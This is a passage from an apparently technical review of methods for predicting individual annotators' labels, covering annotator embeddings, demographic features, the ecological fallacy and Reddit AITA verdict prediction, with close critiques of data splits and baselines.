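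Putting different writers in the training and test data works less well when the writers are language models. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B did a writing task like the one for MNLI. A classifier that read only the new sentence, not the one it was supposed to follow from or contradict, was right 86% to 96% of the time. A follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), found that such classifiers did much better on sentences by other language models than on sentences by people. Different models seem to share writing patterns, so a held-out model isn't very different from the writers in the training data.

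Splitting the data by question writer also doesn't help if a model saw the test questions in pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's recent model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 98.6% on OpenBookQA. But the model could also reproduce 85% of the test questions and their answers word for word, with none of them in its input. Three other recent models reproduced none of the questions.

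### From writing texts to rating them

In a rating task, the text normally contains no information about who rated it, so a text-only model can't distinguish annotators in its training data from new ones. With OpenBookQA it can, because the questions reflect their writers' style. A rating dataset would be an exception if each annotator rated a separate batch of texts on one subject, since the subject could then identify the annotator.

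The two tasks also differ in whether a model should use personal habits. A model that answers a science question by recognising its writer is right for the wrong reason, whereas predicting an individual's ratings requires learning habits, such as that annotator 118 rarely takes offence. If accuracy rises after training includes some of a person's ratings, the model may have learned something useful about that person, which is the aim of adaptation.

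The size of the drops doesn't carry over to rating tasks either. Each question has one writer, so holding out a writer also removes their questions from training. The closest equivalent in rating data is therefore the fully disjoint split, not the annotator split. Geva and colleagues also didn't give their model demographic information about the writers, so their results aren't evidence for or against predicting ratings from age or gender.

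Their warning about difficulty does apply to annotators. Any model that favours the most common rating can easily predict somebody who rates almost every comment "not offensive at all", even if it has never seen that person's labels. A test set with several such people would make new annotators look easy to predict. Researchers could apply the same control, moving a tenth of each held-out annotator's ratings into training and removing the same number of other people's ratings. But the model would have much less to learn from, because a tenth of one annotator's work in Pei and Jurgens' offensiveness data is five ratings, compared with about 190 questions for the top CommonsenseQA writer.

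## Annotator embeddings tested on known and new annotators

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a learned vector for each annotator and tested the model on annotators from its training data and on new ones. The vectors raised accuracy by up to 17 points for known annotators. For new annotators, they made almost no difference on most datasets and lowered accuracy on one.

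### Eight datasets that keep the disagreement

The researchers collected eight existing datasets under the name TID-8, for "The Inherent Disagreement". Each records which annotator gave which label, and the models learn from every annotation separately instead of from a majority vote. Five of the datasets have more than 50 annotators:

| Dataset | What people judged | Annotators | Average annotations each | Possible labels |
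| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | How positive or negative a text is | 1,481 | 41 | 5 |
| Humor | Which of two short texts is funnier, with ties allowed | 1,059 | 133 | 3 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | Whether a tweet is offensive | 819 | 60 | 2 |
| CommitmentBank | Whether a passage implies or contradicts a statement | 496 | 24 | 7 |
| GoEmotions | Whether a Reddit comment is positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral | 82 | 2,361 | 4 |

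Friends QIA, Pejorative and HS-Brexit have only three to six annotators each. Sentiment is the only one of the eight datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues also used.

### Two vectors for one person

An annotator embedding is a vector that identifies one annotator. It starts out meaningless, and training adjusts it to improve predictions for that person.

The annotation embedding is built from the person's labels. The model learns one vector for each possible label, shared by everybody, and averages the vectors of the labels that the person gave to other texts. Suppose somebody's training labels are 2, 2, 3 and 5. When the model trains on the text rated 5, the person's vector is

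(v<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub>) / 3

which leaves out the 5 that the model is supposed to predict. At test time the average covers all four training labels. Two people who use each label equally often get the same vector, even if they used the labels on completely different texts. The annotation embedding can therefore capture how harsh somebody is, but not what they are harsh about.

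The model adds either vector, or both, to the representation of a marker at the start of the text, which it uses to classify the text. Before adding a person's vector a, it multiplies it by a weight:

α = (W<sub>s</sub>s) · (W<sub>a</sub>a)

Here s is the average of the text's word vectors, and W<sub>s</sub> and W<sub>a</sub> are matrices learned in training. The weight is a single number that depends on both the text and the person, so a person's vector can count for a lot in a joke about religion and for little in a joke about cooking. This lets the model learn person-by-text effects as well as general strictness. On Sentiment, annotator embeddings scored 60.2% with the weight and 46.1% without it, slightly worse than using the text alone. But on MultiDomain Agreement, they did about a point better without the weight.

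One Sentiment text is about readers who have faced age discrimination. Four annotators rated it −1, 0, −2 and −2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four and was right once. With both embeddings, the model predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2 and was right three times.

### The same model on known and new people

For the test on known annotators, Deng and colleagues divided each person's labels between training and test data. For the test on new annotators, they trained on 70% of the people and tested on the other 30%. They tried six models on known annotators but only BERT-base on new ones. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs:

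| Method | Sentiment: known | Sentiment: new | Humor: known | Humor: new | GoEmotions: known | GoEmotions: new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 47.1 | 43.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| Annotator embedding | 60.2 | 40.8 | 58.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Annotation embedding | 62.9 | 37.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 61.3 |
| Both embeddings | 64.6 | 37.9 | 53.9 | 53.5 | 69.9 | 62.0 |
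| Always the commonest label | 37.5 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| Each person's own commonest label | 49.5 | – | 45.7 | – | 41.3 | – |

On GoEmotions, the annotator embedding raised scores by 7 points for known annotators and lowered them by 1 point for new ones. On Humor, it raised scores by 4 points for known annotators and lowered them by 1 for new ones. On Sentiment, using both embeddings raised scores by 17.5 points for known annotators and lowered them by 6 for new ones.

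The sentiment results also show how much a rating can depend on the rater. For known annotators, always predicting the person's own most common label, without using the text, was right 49.5% of the time, more often than a model given only the text. For new annotators, the text-only model was barely better than always guessing the most common label, and every model with embeddings was worse than that guess.

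Deng and colleagues also tried putting the annotator's ID before the text, as Geva and colleagues had done with question writers. This had helped in Geva's study, but it lowered BERT-base's accuracy on known annotators in all eight of Deng's datasets, by 8 points on Sentiment. So the failure of one way of encoding identity doesn't show that identity is useless.

### Familiar texts in both tests

Deng and colleagues call their test on known annotators the "annotation split", and its setup varies by dataset. For Humor, GoEmotions, CommitmentBank and Pejorative, they split the labels themselves and used 70% for training. The training data can therefore include other people's labels for a test text, as in a random annotation split. For the other four datasets, they kept the original training and test sets. MultiDomain Agreement's original test set included people who were absent from training,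 so the researchers dropped 4,746 of these people's labels to keep this a test on known annotators.

Friends QIA consists of questions and indirect answers from the television series *Friends*, and all three annotators labelled every exchange. The original division holds out whole texts, so the test is an instance split. The benchmark's Hugging Face page lists 1,872 labels for the test on known annotators, three for each of 624 held-out exchanges. It lists 5,619 labels for the test on new annotators, which are one person's labels for every exchange. The other two people's labels for the same exchanges are all in the training data.

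The three annotators disagreed about only four exchanges, so a model that had memorised the training labels would predict the third annotator almost perfectly. The text-only BERT-base scored 61.8% on known annotators and 84.6% on the new one, but this 23-point gap does not show that new annotators are easier to predict.

Humor and GoEmotions allow a fairer comparison of the two tests because the same texts can appear in both and the text-only model scored almost the same in each. Harder texts therefore can't explain why the embeddings lost their advantage on new annotators in these datasets. On Sentiment, the most common label makes up a different share of each test set, so only scores in the same column can be safely compared.

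### What vector does a stranger get?

A new annotator has no trained annotator embedding. The annotation embedding is also undefined, because its formula averages the person's training labels and a new annotator has none. Deng and colleagues don't say what they used in place of the missing vectors. They might have used zeros, or random numbers that training never adjusted.

Either choice would give the model no information about the person. The test could therefore show whether uninformative embeddings do harm, but it couldn't show embeddings helping, except by chance. The 6-point loss on Sentiment probably reflects how heavily the model's predictions depended on the vectors. Deng and colleagues instead conclude from the annotation embedding's poor result that group tendencies are difficult to learn for unknown annotators. That doesn't follow if the vector contained no information about the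 new person's tendencies.

A better test of the annotation embedding would give the model a few labels from each new person. All annotators share the label vectors, so the model could adapt to a new person by averaging the vectors for their labels, without further training. The paper doesn't report trying this.

### A minimal loss or no gain

Deng and colleagues conclude that the performance loss on new annotators is "minimal to none" on four of the five larger datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues cite the same experiment and stress that the embeddings don't beat a text-only baseline for new annotators. Both descriptions fit the results. On Humor, GoEmotions, MultiDomain Agreement and CommitmentBank, every version with embeddings scored from 1.5 points below to 0.02 points above the text-only model.

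The loss is minimal only relative to the text-only model. With the same embeddings, accuracy on GoEmotions fell from 70.0% for known annotators to 62.0% for new ones.

Which description matters depends on the use. A company that mostly serves regular users might want to know whether adding embeddings would harm its predictions for an occasional newcomer. A loss of about a point is reassuring for that purpose, although the Sentiment result is a reason for caution. Simulating people outside the dataset requires a gain over the text-only model, so Orlikowski and colleagues' reading is the relevant one for generalisation to new people. Deng and colleagues don't claim such a gain, and they say that new annotators were not the main focus of their paper.

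Two datasets appear to be exceptions to the lack of a gain. On Humor, the annotation embedding raised macro-F1 for new annotators from 46.6 to 47.6, a statistically significant difference, while accuracy fell by about a point. The model may have predicted a rare answer more often, which can raise macro-F1 even as accuracy falls. On HS-Brexit, the annotator embedding raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.3%, but the test set consists of only two people, and always answering "not hate speech" would have been right 95.1% of the time.

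None of these models received any demographic information, so their failure on new annotators isn't evidence against demographics.

### Do the vectors reflect demographics?

After training, Deng and colleagues sorted the Sentiment annotators into five clusters by annotation embedding and listed the most common age, gender, education and other demographic traits in each. The lists differed between clusters, and the researchers concluded that the embeddings can be grounded in demographic features.

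This is weak evidence because of how the researchers measured prevalence. To correct for unequal group sizes, they divided the number of people from a category in the cluster by the number from that category in the whole dataset. If only one annotator were 100 or older, that person's cluster would contain 100% of the category, and "100 or older" would probably become its most prevalent age. In one of the five clusters, the most prevalent categories were in fact 100 or older, non-binary and no high-school diploma. This looks more like an effect of rare categories than a shared way of rating. The researchers also didn't test whether demographics could predict which cluster a person belongs to.

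In discussing HS-Brexit, however, Deng and colleagues conclude that a single demographic feature is not enough to explain how somebody labels texts. The dataset's six annotators were three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people. When a tweet said that Islam has no place in Europe, only one of the Muslim immigrants labelled it hate speech, compared with two of the others.

### Many more datasets, but no new people

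Lowmanstone and colleagues found that annotators who disagree with others are harder to predict. They used 15 algorithms and 46 datasets, including four from TID-8. Their test data included only known annotators.

To split a dataset, they shuffled its annotations and moved them into the training set until every text and every annotator had at least one annotation there. From the remainder, they took 5% of all annotations for testing, and they trained on everything else. This is a random split of annotations in which every text and annotator in the test set also appears in the training set.

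They measured each annotator's disagreement as the share of other people who rated the same text differently, averaged over the texts the annotator rated. An annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average had a mean squared error 0.025 higher, where 1 is the square of the full rating range. On a five-point scale, that is 0.4 squared points, which would raise a typical error from 1 point to about 1.2.

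This is partly arithmetic. A person who disagrees with everybody else tends to be far from the average rating of each text, so any algorithm that relies on that average will have larger errors for that person. One of the 15 algorithms predicts only the average. But the result suggests that the more elaborate algorithms don't make up the difference by learning from such people's past labels.

Having fewer labels from a person had almost no effect (a coefficient of 0.001, p = 0.158). Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold ratings from a personalised system are unlikely to get much worse predictions, though they caution that their evidence is only correlational. This result does not justify the same conclusion about people with no labels. In the earlier example, where lasting differences between people accounted for 30% of the variance, going from 35 labels to 70 raises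 the explained share only from 28% to 29%, while going from none to five raises it from zero to about 20%.

The study would have trouble detecting that first steep rise. People with few annotations seldom appear in the test set, because at least one annotation from each person goes into the training set. The regression also gives more weight to people with more test annotations, and it fits a straight line to a relationship that probably flattens out.

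Some of the algorithms couldn't make a personal prediction for a new annotator. The multitask models, for example, have a separate output only for each person in the training data. Lowmanstone and colleagues also left out demographics because of concerns about using them to predict behaviour, so the algorithms would have only the text and other people's labels to predict how a new annotator would label it.

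## Conflicting results from models given demographics

Before anyone fine-tuned Llama 3 on annotators' profiles, several researchers added demographics to smaller models of individual annotators. Two teams got conflicting results on the same dataset. Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse, while *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that demographics made no significant difference.

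### Three models of the same annotators

The dataset comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Nearly all of the 107,620 comments have five ratings, and a typical annotator rated about 20 comments. The annotators also answered questions about themselves and their experiences online.

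*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used these data to build a system that lets a moderator choose a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws jurors from the dataset's annotators and predicts how each would rate a new comment. It is designed like a film recommender. A language model turns the comment into a vector, and a second network combines this with learned vectors for the annotator and for each of the annotator's groups. Some of the second network's layers multiply features together, so it can learn, for example, that age matters more among men than among women.

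Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 new comments by predicting the ratings of annotators whose other ratings it was trained on. That is the right test for this use, since every juror comes from the dataset. The full model's errors were also more equal between groups. A standard classifier's average error was 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's was 0.65 and 0.62.

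Fleisig and colleagues put their one-sentence profile of the annotator before the comment. They could add another sentence with survey answers, such as which kinds of website the person uses and whether the person thinks toxic comments are a problem. They also held out 5,000 comments, so the annotators again occur in both training and test data. The table gives the mean absolute error of both models, which is the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating:

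| Information about the annotator | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (text only) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ID | – | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | – | 0.69 |

The two studies agree closely on demographics, which reduced the error by 0.09 points in each. They disagree about IDs.

In the 2023 study, Orlikowski and colleagues sampled 5,002 of the annotators, with an average of 22 ratings each, and reduced the ratings to "toxic" (2 to 4) and "non-toxic" (0 or 1). Their baseline has a separate output layer for each annotator on top of a shared language model, so it already uses each annotator's identity. To add demographics, they inserted a layer for each group, such as one for women and one for men, between the language model and the individual output layers. They also trained a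 control model with the same number of parameters, but shuffled people between groups so that the groups carried no demographic information.

These are macro-F1 scores for some of the groups, again on new comments and known annotators:

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
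| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 65 or older | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For the youngest annotators, real age groups seem to add a point, but the control's meaningless groups add just as much.

### Why the results differ

All three studies had about 20 labels per person and tested models on new comments labeled by annotators seen in training. Differences in the dataset, the number of labels per person, or the split therefore can't explain the conflict.

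The main difference is what each study compared. Fleisig and colleagues added demographics to a model that knew nothing about the annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues added them to a model that had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which reflect the effects of the person's groups. The earlier example, in which group effects account for 5% of the variance and person effects for 25%, shows how little would be left to gain. Suppose the model knows the group effect exactly and combines it with the person's labels in the best possible way:

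| Training labels from this person | Variance explained with ID | With ID and group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| 17 | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The annotators in the 2023 study had about 17 training labels each. With that many labels, also knowing an annotator's demographic group improves predictions by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The same group effect would improve predictions for a new annotator by 5 points, so the null result for known annotators isn't evidence that demographics are useless for new ones.

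This doesn't explain why demographics also helped Fleisig and colleagues' model when it had IDs, reducing the error from 0.92 to 0.85. The likely reason is that the model couldn't use its IDs. The researchers had no real IDs, so they gave a number to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. More than 91% of these sets belonged to a single annotator. The number should therefore identify a person about as well as the answers do, but the model's error was 0.92 with the number and 0.69 with the answers. Gordon and colleagues, who used a learned vector for each annotator, got their best result with IDs. Deng and colleagues likewise found that writing the ID before the text made predictions worse, while learned vectors improved them for known annotators.

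Some people may also have received more than one number. Orlikowski and colleagues found that some annotators in this dataset gave different answers about themselves at different times, and each set of answers would have received its own number.

The studies also tested different attributes. The 2023 study tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one at a time, and left out race. When Fleisig and colleagues trained models on single features, the error was 1.0 for gender, education and LGBT status, 0.98 for age and 0.88 for race, compared with 0.88 for the text-only model. So their results don't show a benefit from any of the 2023 study's four attributes alone either. But it is odd that adding gender made a model so much worse. Four of these models had identical errors on all three of the paper's measures, which suggests that they had learned to predict little more than a typical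 rating.

### Shared patterns or recognised people?

The gain from full demographics may come partly from recognising individuals, since a detailed profile can work partly as an ID for an annotator in the training data. With six attributes, this dataset has about 2,500 profiles for some 17,000 people, an average of about seven people per profile. Fleisig and colleagues used eight attributes, which can narrow a profile further.

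One of their results is harder to explain this way. A model with only race, social media use and the person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had the same error as the model with full demographics, 0.79. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these features, with a standard deviation of 142, so a few combinations must have been very common, and the average annotator shared theirs with nearly 700 others. The model can't have been recognising individuals in groups that large, so it probably learned patterns that different people share. But two of the three features are survey answers, and one of those, the opinion about toxic posts, is close to what the annotators were rating. The result is better evidence for asking people about their attitudes than for using demographics.

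Shuffling could separate the two explanations for any gain from full profiles. Researchers would give each annotator someone else's complete profile and use it consistently in training and testing. A rare profile would still identify the annotator it was assigned to but would no longer describe that person, so any remaining gain would come from identification. Neither Fleisig and colleagues nor Gordon and colleagues report such a control.

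### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's traits from a group average. Orlikowski and colleagues trace the idea to a 1950 article by W. S. Robinson. In their example, White annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every White annotator is.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups rate the same comment:

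| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Group B | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 3.05 |

The difference of 0.3 points is about as large as the gap between Black and White annotators in Pei and Jurgens' offensiveness data. With the same proportions and 1,000 people per group, it would be highly statistically significant. But it says very little about any one person:

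- If you pick one person from each group at random, the person from B gives the higher rating 46% of the time and the person from A does so 33% of the time. Otherwise they tie.
- Always guessing 3 is right for 25% of people. Knowing the group doesn't improve this, because no rating has more than 25% in either group.
- Guessing each group's mean instead of the overall mean of 2.9 reduces the typical error (the root mean square) from 1.28 points to 1.27. Group membership explains 1.4% of the variance.

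So there's no contradiction between studies that find significant group differences and studies that find demographics nearly useless for predicting individuals.

Using group membership as weak evidence isn't a fallacy, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that it can serve as a starting estimate. They expect demographics to help more when the texts are about the annotators' own groups, since other studies have found, for example, that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic comments as more toxic. The comments in Kumar and colleagues' dataset cover toxicity in general, so averaging over them may hide effects like this.

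### One answer copied into several rows

*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) reports a much larger gain from demographics, but its model predicts how much annotators disagree about a text rather than each person's answer. For example, if two of three annotators call a post inoffensive and one calls it offensive, the correct output is one third.

One study fine-tuned RoBERTa on two datasets with annotator demographics and compared two ways of adding them. The first puts the text and all the annotators' profiles in a single row. The second makes a separate row for each annotator, with the text, that person's profile and the same correct output. On social media posts, F1 was 66.0 with the text alone, 65.4 with all the profiles in one row, and 85.6 with one profile per row.

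The second format's advantage more likely comes from repeating each text together with its answer, since one person's profile is unlikely to reveal more about a disagreement than the profiles of everyone involved. Wan and colleagues don't state how they divided the rows between training and testing. If they put a random 80% into training, then 96% of the test rows for posts with three annotators would have their text and correct output in the training data.

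The results on the other dataset, which consists of rules about social behaviour, fit this explanation. The mean squared error fell from 0.056 with the text alone to 0.009 with one full profile per row, but it also fell to 0.008 with only the person's age or only their gender. If demographics were responsible for the improvement, a full profile should help more than gender alone.

Wan and colleagues then gave the model 140 artificial profiles for each text, to see whether a disagreement came from the text or from the choice of annotators. On the social rules, the predictions for most texts changed little across profiles. That doesn't show that people with those profiles would react alike, because each text had the same correct output in training regardless of which of its annotators was described, which encouraged the model to ignore the profile.

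### Experts for demographic groups

A more recent model tries to build demographics into its structure. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, introduced DEM-MoE, a "mixture of experts". The experts are small networks that all receive the same input x, which joins three vectors: one for the text, one for the annotator and one for the annotator's demographics. Another small network, the gate, computes a weight p<sub>j</sub> for each expert and selects the two or three experts with the largest weights. The model then combines their outputs:

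h = Σ p<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub>(x)

where f<sub>j</sub>(x) is the output of expert j and the sum covers only the selected experts. A final layer turns h into a rating. The idea is that some experts will specialise in how particular groups judge texts.

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets, including Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. DEM-MoE had the lowest error on the toxicity data for every demographic category, and also did well on ratings of offensiveness and of how doctors speak to patients. A fine-tuned Llama model did best on the safety conversations.

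These comparisons don't show that demographics caused the improvement. Two of the other models use the annotator's identity without demographics, but they differ from DEM-MoE in other ways too, and one doesn't take the text as input. DEM-MoE also has a vector for each annotator, and the paper reports no version without that vector or without demographics. Xu and colleagues found that DEM-MoE uses different experts for different groups, but their training objective includes a term for this specialisation, so this finding isn't independent evidence that the groups judge differently.

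They write that their evaluation measures generalisation to new content and "unfamiliar annotators", although they split the data by text and allowed annotators to recur. They report annotator overlaps of 92% for offensiveness, 91% for politeness, 87% for the doctors, 85% for safety and 40% for toxicity. It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Every annotator in the safety data rated every conversation, so splitting by text alone would give an overlap of 100%. In the toxicity data, people rated 20 or more comments each, so after a random split by text almost everyone in the test set would also have labels in the training set. The 40% therefore probably doesn't mean that 60% of the test annotators were new. If it did, the toxicity result would be much stronger evidence about new people.

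An appendix does evaluate predictions for new annotators separately. The model gives all of them the same default annotator vector, so only their demographics distinguish them. This could have tested demographics well, but the researchers averaged the predictions for each text before computing the error and the correlation with human ratings. A model can predict an average well without telling people apart, as with the Reddit comment in the opening example. The appendix also compares the spread of predicted and actual ratings, but a model can get the spread right while assigning the ratings to the wrong people.

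Xu and colleagues also prompted language models to rate texts as people with given profiles would, and added these simulated annotations to the training data. The best prompted model on average, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, still had a larger error than always predicting the dataset's mean on politeness (0.93 compared with 0.85) and on the doctors (1.02 compared with 0.87). Adding the simulated annotations improved DEM-MoE on offensiveness and safety but not on the doctors.

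None of these five studies compares individual predictions for new annotators with a text-only baseline:

| Study | Split | Comparison with an ID | Conclusion the results support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gordon and colleagues | Instance | Groups with and without an ID, but no ID alone | For known annotators, IDs add much more than groups do |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Instance | Yes, but with IDs written as text | Profiles and survey answers improve predictions for known annotators |
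| Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) | Instance | Yes, the baseline has a layer for each annotator | Single attributes add nothing detectable once the model knows the annotator |
| Wan and colleagues | Not stated | None | None about individual labels |
| Xu and colleagues | Instance, with some new annotators | Only with separate models that use IDs but no demographics | The whole system predicts well on several datasets, for reasons the study doesn't isolate |

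## Predicting Reddit users' verdicts on new disputes and for new users

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users comment with a verdict, usually YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"). If a man asks whether he was wrong to send his girlfriend out of their apartment for poker night, one user may answer NTA and another YTA. The task is to predict which verdict a particular user will give to a particular post, so the posts are the texts and the commenting users are the annotators.

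Welch, Plepi and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Interpersonal Conflict Types and their Impact on Perception Classification*, collected about 21,000 posts with 364,000 verdicts. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, kept the users with more than five verdicts, which left about 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people, or roughly ten per post and 16 per user. About 70% of these verdicts are NTA.

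Unlike paid annotators, these users choose which disputes to judge and can read other people's comments first, so their verdicts on a post may agree more than independent ratings would. They have also written many other comments, which a model can use as information about them.

### New posts were harder than new users

Plepi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model that read the title of a post together with some information about the user. It did not read the comment that came with the verdict. They tried five ways of representing a user:

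- **Averaged comments:** a language model turns each of the user's comments on other posts into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the user.
- **Priming:** randomly chosen text from the user's other comments goes in front of the title.
- **Authorship attribution:** a network learns to guess who wrote a comment. The user's vector counts how often the network attributes their comments to each user it knows.
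- **Graph:** a network links users who commented on the same post, and each user's vector draws on those of their neighbours.
- **ID only:** an identifier for the user is added to the title.

The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 in percent:

| Information about the user | Annotator split (new users) | Instance split (new posts) | Random annotation split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID only | 84.3 / 81.1 | 66.7 / 55.0 | 85.1 / 82.1 |
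| Averaged comments | 86.0 / 83.2 | 66.5 / 56.2 | 86.1 / 83.3 |
| Authorship attribution | 85.2 / 82.3 | 68.4 / 56.1 | 85.5 / 82.4 |
| Graph | 85.6 / 82.7 | 67.8 / 54.4 | 86.0 / 83.0 |
| Priming | 70.2 / 41.2 | 69.6 / 52.9 | 83.9 / 80.6 |
| Always NTA | 70 / 41 | 71 / 42 | 70 / 41 |

(The macro-F1 scores in the last row follow from the accuracies.)

On new posts, every model was less accurate than always answering NTA but had a higher macro-F1. On new users, four of the five models did almost as well as when both the users and the posts were familiar. The fifth, priming, got the same scores as a model that answers NTA every time. It may have learned only to give that answer in that training run.

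The row for IDs shows that the high scores come from what the model learned about the posts. With only an uninformative ID for each new user, it was still right 84.3% of the time. It had seen most of these titles in training with other people's verdicts, so it could learn how users generally judged each post. Suppose 95% of users agree about half of the posts and 75% agree about the other half. A model that memorised each post's most common verdict would then be right 85% of the time without any information about the users.

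A second experiment supports this explanation. Plepi and colleagues also trained models to infer a user's verdict from their comment on the post, after removing expressions such as "NTA". One version had only the title and the comment, with no separate information about the user. Its accuracy was 91.7% on the random split, 91.2% for new users and 83.0% on new posts. It could have recognised familiar users by their writing, but its accuracy was only half a point lower for new users, where this was impossible.

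Verdicts on new posts may also seem harder to predict than they need to be, because the model sees only the title, while users read the whole story before judging. When Plepi and colleagues tried the full posts in preliminary experiments, accuracy rose slightly but macro-F1 fell.

### Why new users are still the stricter test

Plepi and colleagues conclude that experience with particular situations helps a model more than experience with particular people. Their scores support this, since the ID model lost 18.4 points of accuracy when the posts were new and 0.8 points when the users were new. But the scores don't show that the models learned something about people in general, because a model that makes little use of information about users would also do about equally well on known and new users.

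The annotator split is still the stricter test of a claim about people, such as the claim that a model has learned how parents judge family disputes. To succeed under this split, the model has to have learned something that parents share, whereas it could succeed under the instance split by learning the habits of each parent in the training data.

Plepi and colleagues report no text-only baseline for predicting verdicts, so the gain from information about new users is uncertain. The ID model is the nearest substitute, and averaged comments scored 2.1 points higher than it in macro-F1 on new users. This suggests that a person's comments can help even if the model has never trained on that person's verdicts. The true gain could be smaller, since an unfamiliar ID might make predictions worse than no ID would. Deng and colleagues' embeddings worsened predictions of new annotators' sentiment ratings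 in this way.

Plepi and colleagues did not test new users on new posts. Almost every user is connected to every other through posts they have both judged, so separating both users and posts would require discarding many verdicts, and the smaller training set would confound the results. They could have controlled for this by comparing against a random split of the same size, as Geva and colleagues did with question writers.

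The missing baseline also affects another finding. They grouped the posts by how close the people in the dispute were, and found that the models predicted verdicts best for family disputes and worst for disputes between strangers or co-workers. With averaged comments, macro-F1 on new posts was 65.7 for family, 62.1 for friends and other close relationships, and 59.2 for distant ones. They concluded that personalisation helps more when the relationship is closer. But Welch and colleagues had found the same order (79.0, 76.7 and 75.9) with a model that inferred verdicts from comments and had no user representation, so verdicts on family disputes may be easier to predict for all users.

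### What users reveal about themselves

Plepi and colleagues extracted some users' ages and genders, but only to compare accuracy between groups. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* which kinds of personal information improve the predictions. They used 3.6 million other comments by the same users on the forum, none of them on the 21,000 posts in the dataset.

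They looked for self-disclosures, which are statements people make about themselves, and sorted them into four types. Demographics covers age, gender and a broad class of "I am…" statements. Experiences covers hobbies, possessions and work. The other two are attitudes ("I think it's ridiculous that…") and relationships ("I have a friend…"). For each type, the model received up to five of the user's comments containing such a statement, chosen for their similarity to the post. These are the results on new posts by known users:

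| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| With relationships | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| With experiences | 66.7 | 56.0 |
| With attitudes | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| With demographics | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Five at random | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| All | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| The five most similar to the post | 71.4 | 62.6 |

Demographic disclosures did best of the four types, as Henderson and colleagues had predicted. They raised macro-F1 by 3.5 points over no comments and left accuracy unchanged, so the model probably got more of the rarer YTA verdicts right but more NTA verdicts wrong. Five random comments did nearly as well, which suggests that the gain isn't due mainly to demographics. Henderson and colleagues also write that demographics significantly outperformed using all comments, but using all comments has the higher scores in their table.

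The ranking of the types is also uncertain because it may partly reflect how much text was available for each type, not just how informative each type is. About 69% of users had at least five comments with demographics, compared with 48% for experiences, so the model had less text about many users in the experiences condition.

### More than an attribute

A comment that mentions the writer's age contains much more information than an age field. One of the study's examples comes from a 22-year-old whose mother is telling everyone that she won't spend much on Christmas. Besides the writer's age, the sentence reveals a family situation, a grievance and a writing style. A model might use any of these, so better predictions from such comments don't show that age itself was useful.

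When Henderson and colleagues gave the model single sentences instead of whole comments, the benefit of selecting by similarity disappeared. The five most similar sentences gave a macro-F1 of 57.4, compared with 62.6 for the five most similar comments. A single sentence is closer to an isolated fact about the person, so the surrounding text seems to matter.

A user's comments may include verdicts on other disputes. Several of the example comments that Henderson and colleagues print begin with NTA or YTA for this reason. Given such a comment, the model receives one of the person's own labels along with what they disclose about themselves. Some of the gain from a user's comments may therefore come from adapting to that person's labels.

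The rules for finding disclosures are also error-prone. Henderson and colleagues checked 100 comments of each type by hand and found that 9 in demographics, 11 in relationships, 17 in attitudes and 25 in experiences weren't clean self-disclosures. For example, the rules can count "I have had concerns" as a possession. The demographic category is especially loose because one of its rules accepts "I am" or "I'm" followed by almost anything. It would match "I'm glad I could help", which contains no demographic information. A simpler record of age and gender might have produced a smaller gain, or none.

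### Similar disputes or the same person?

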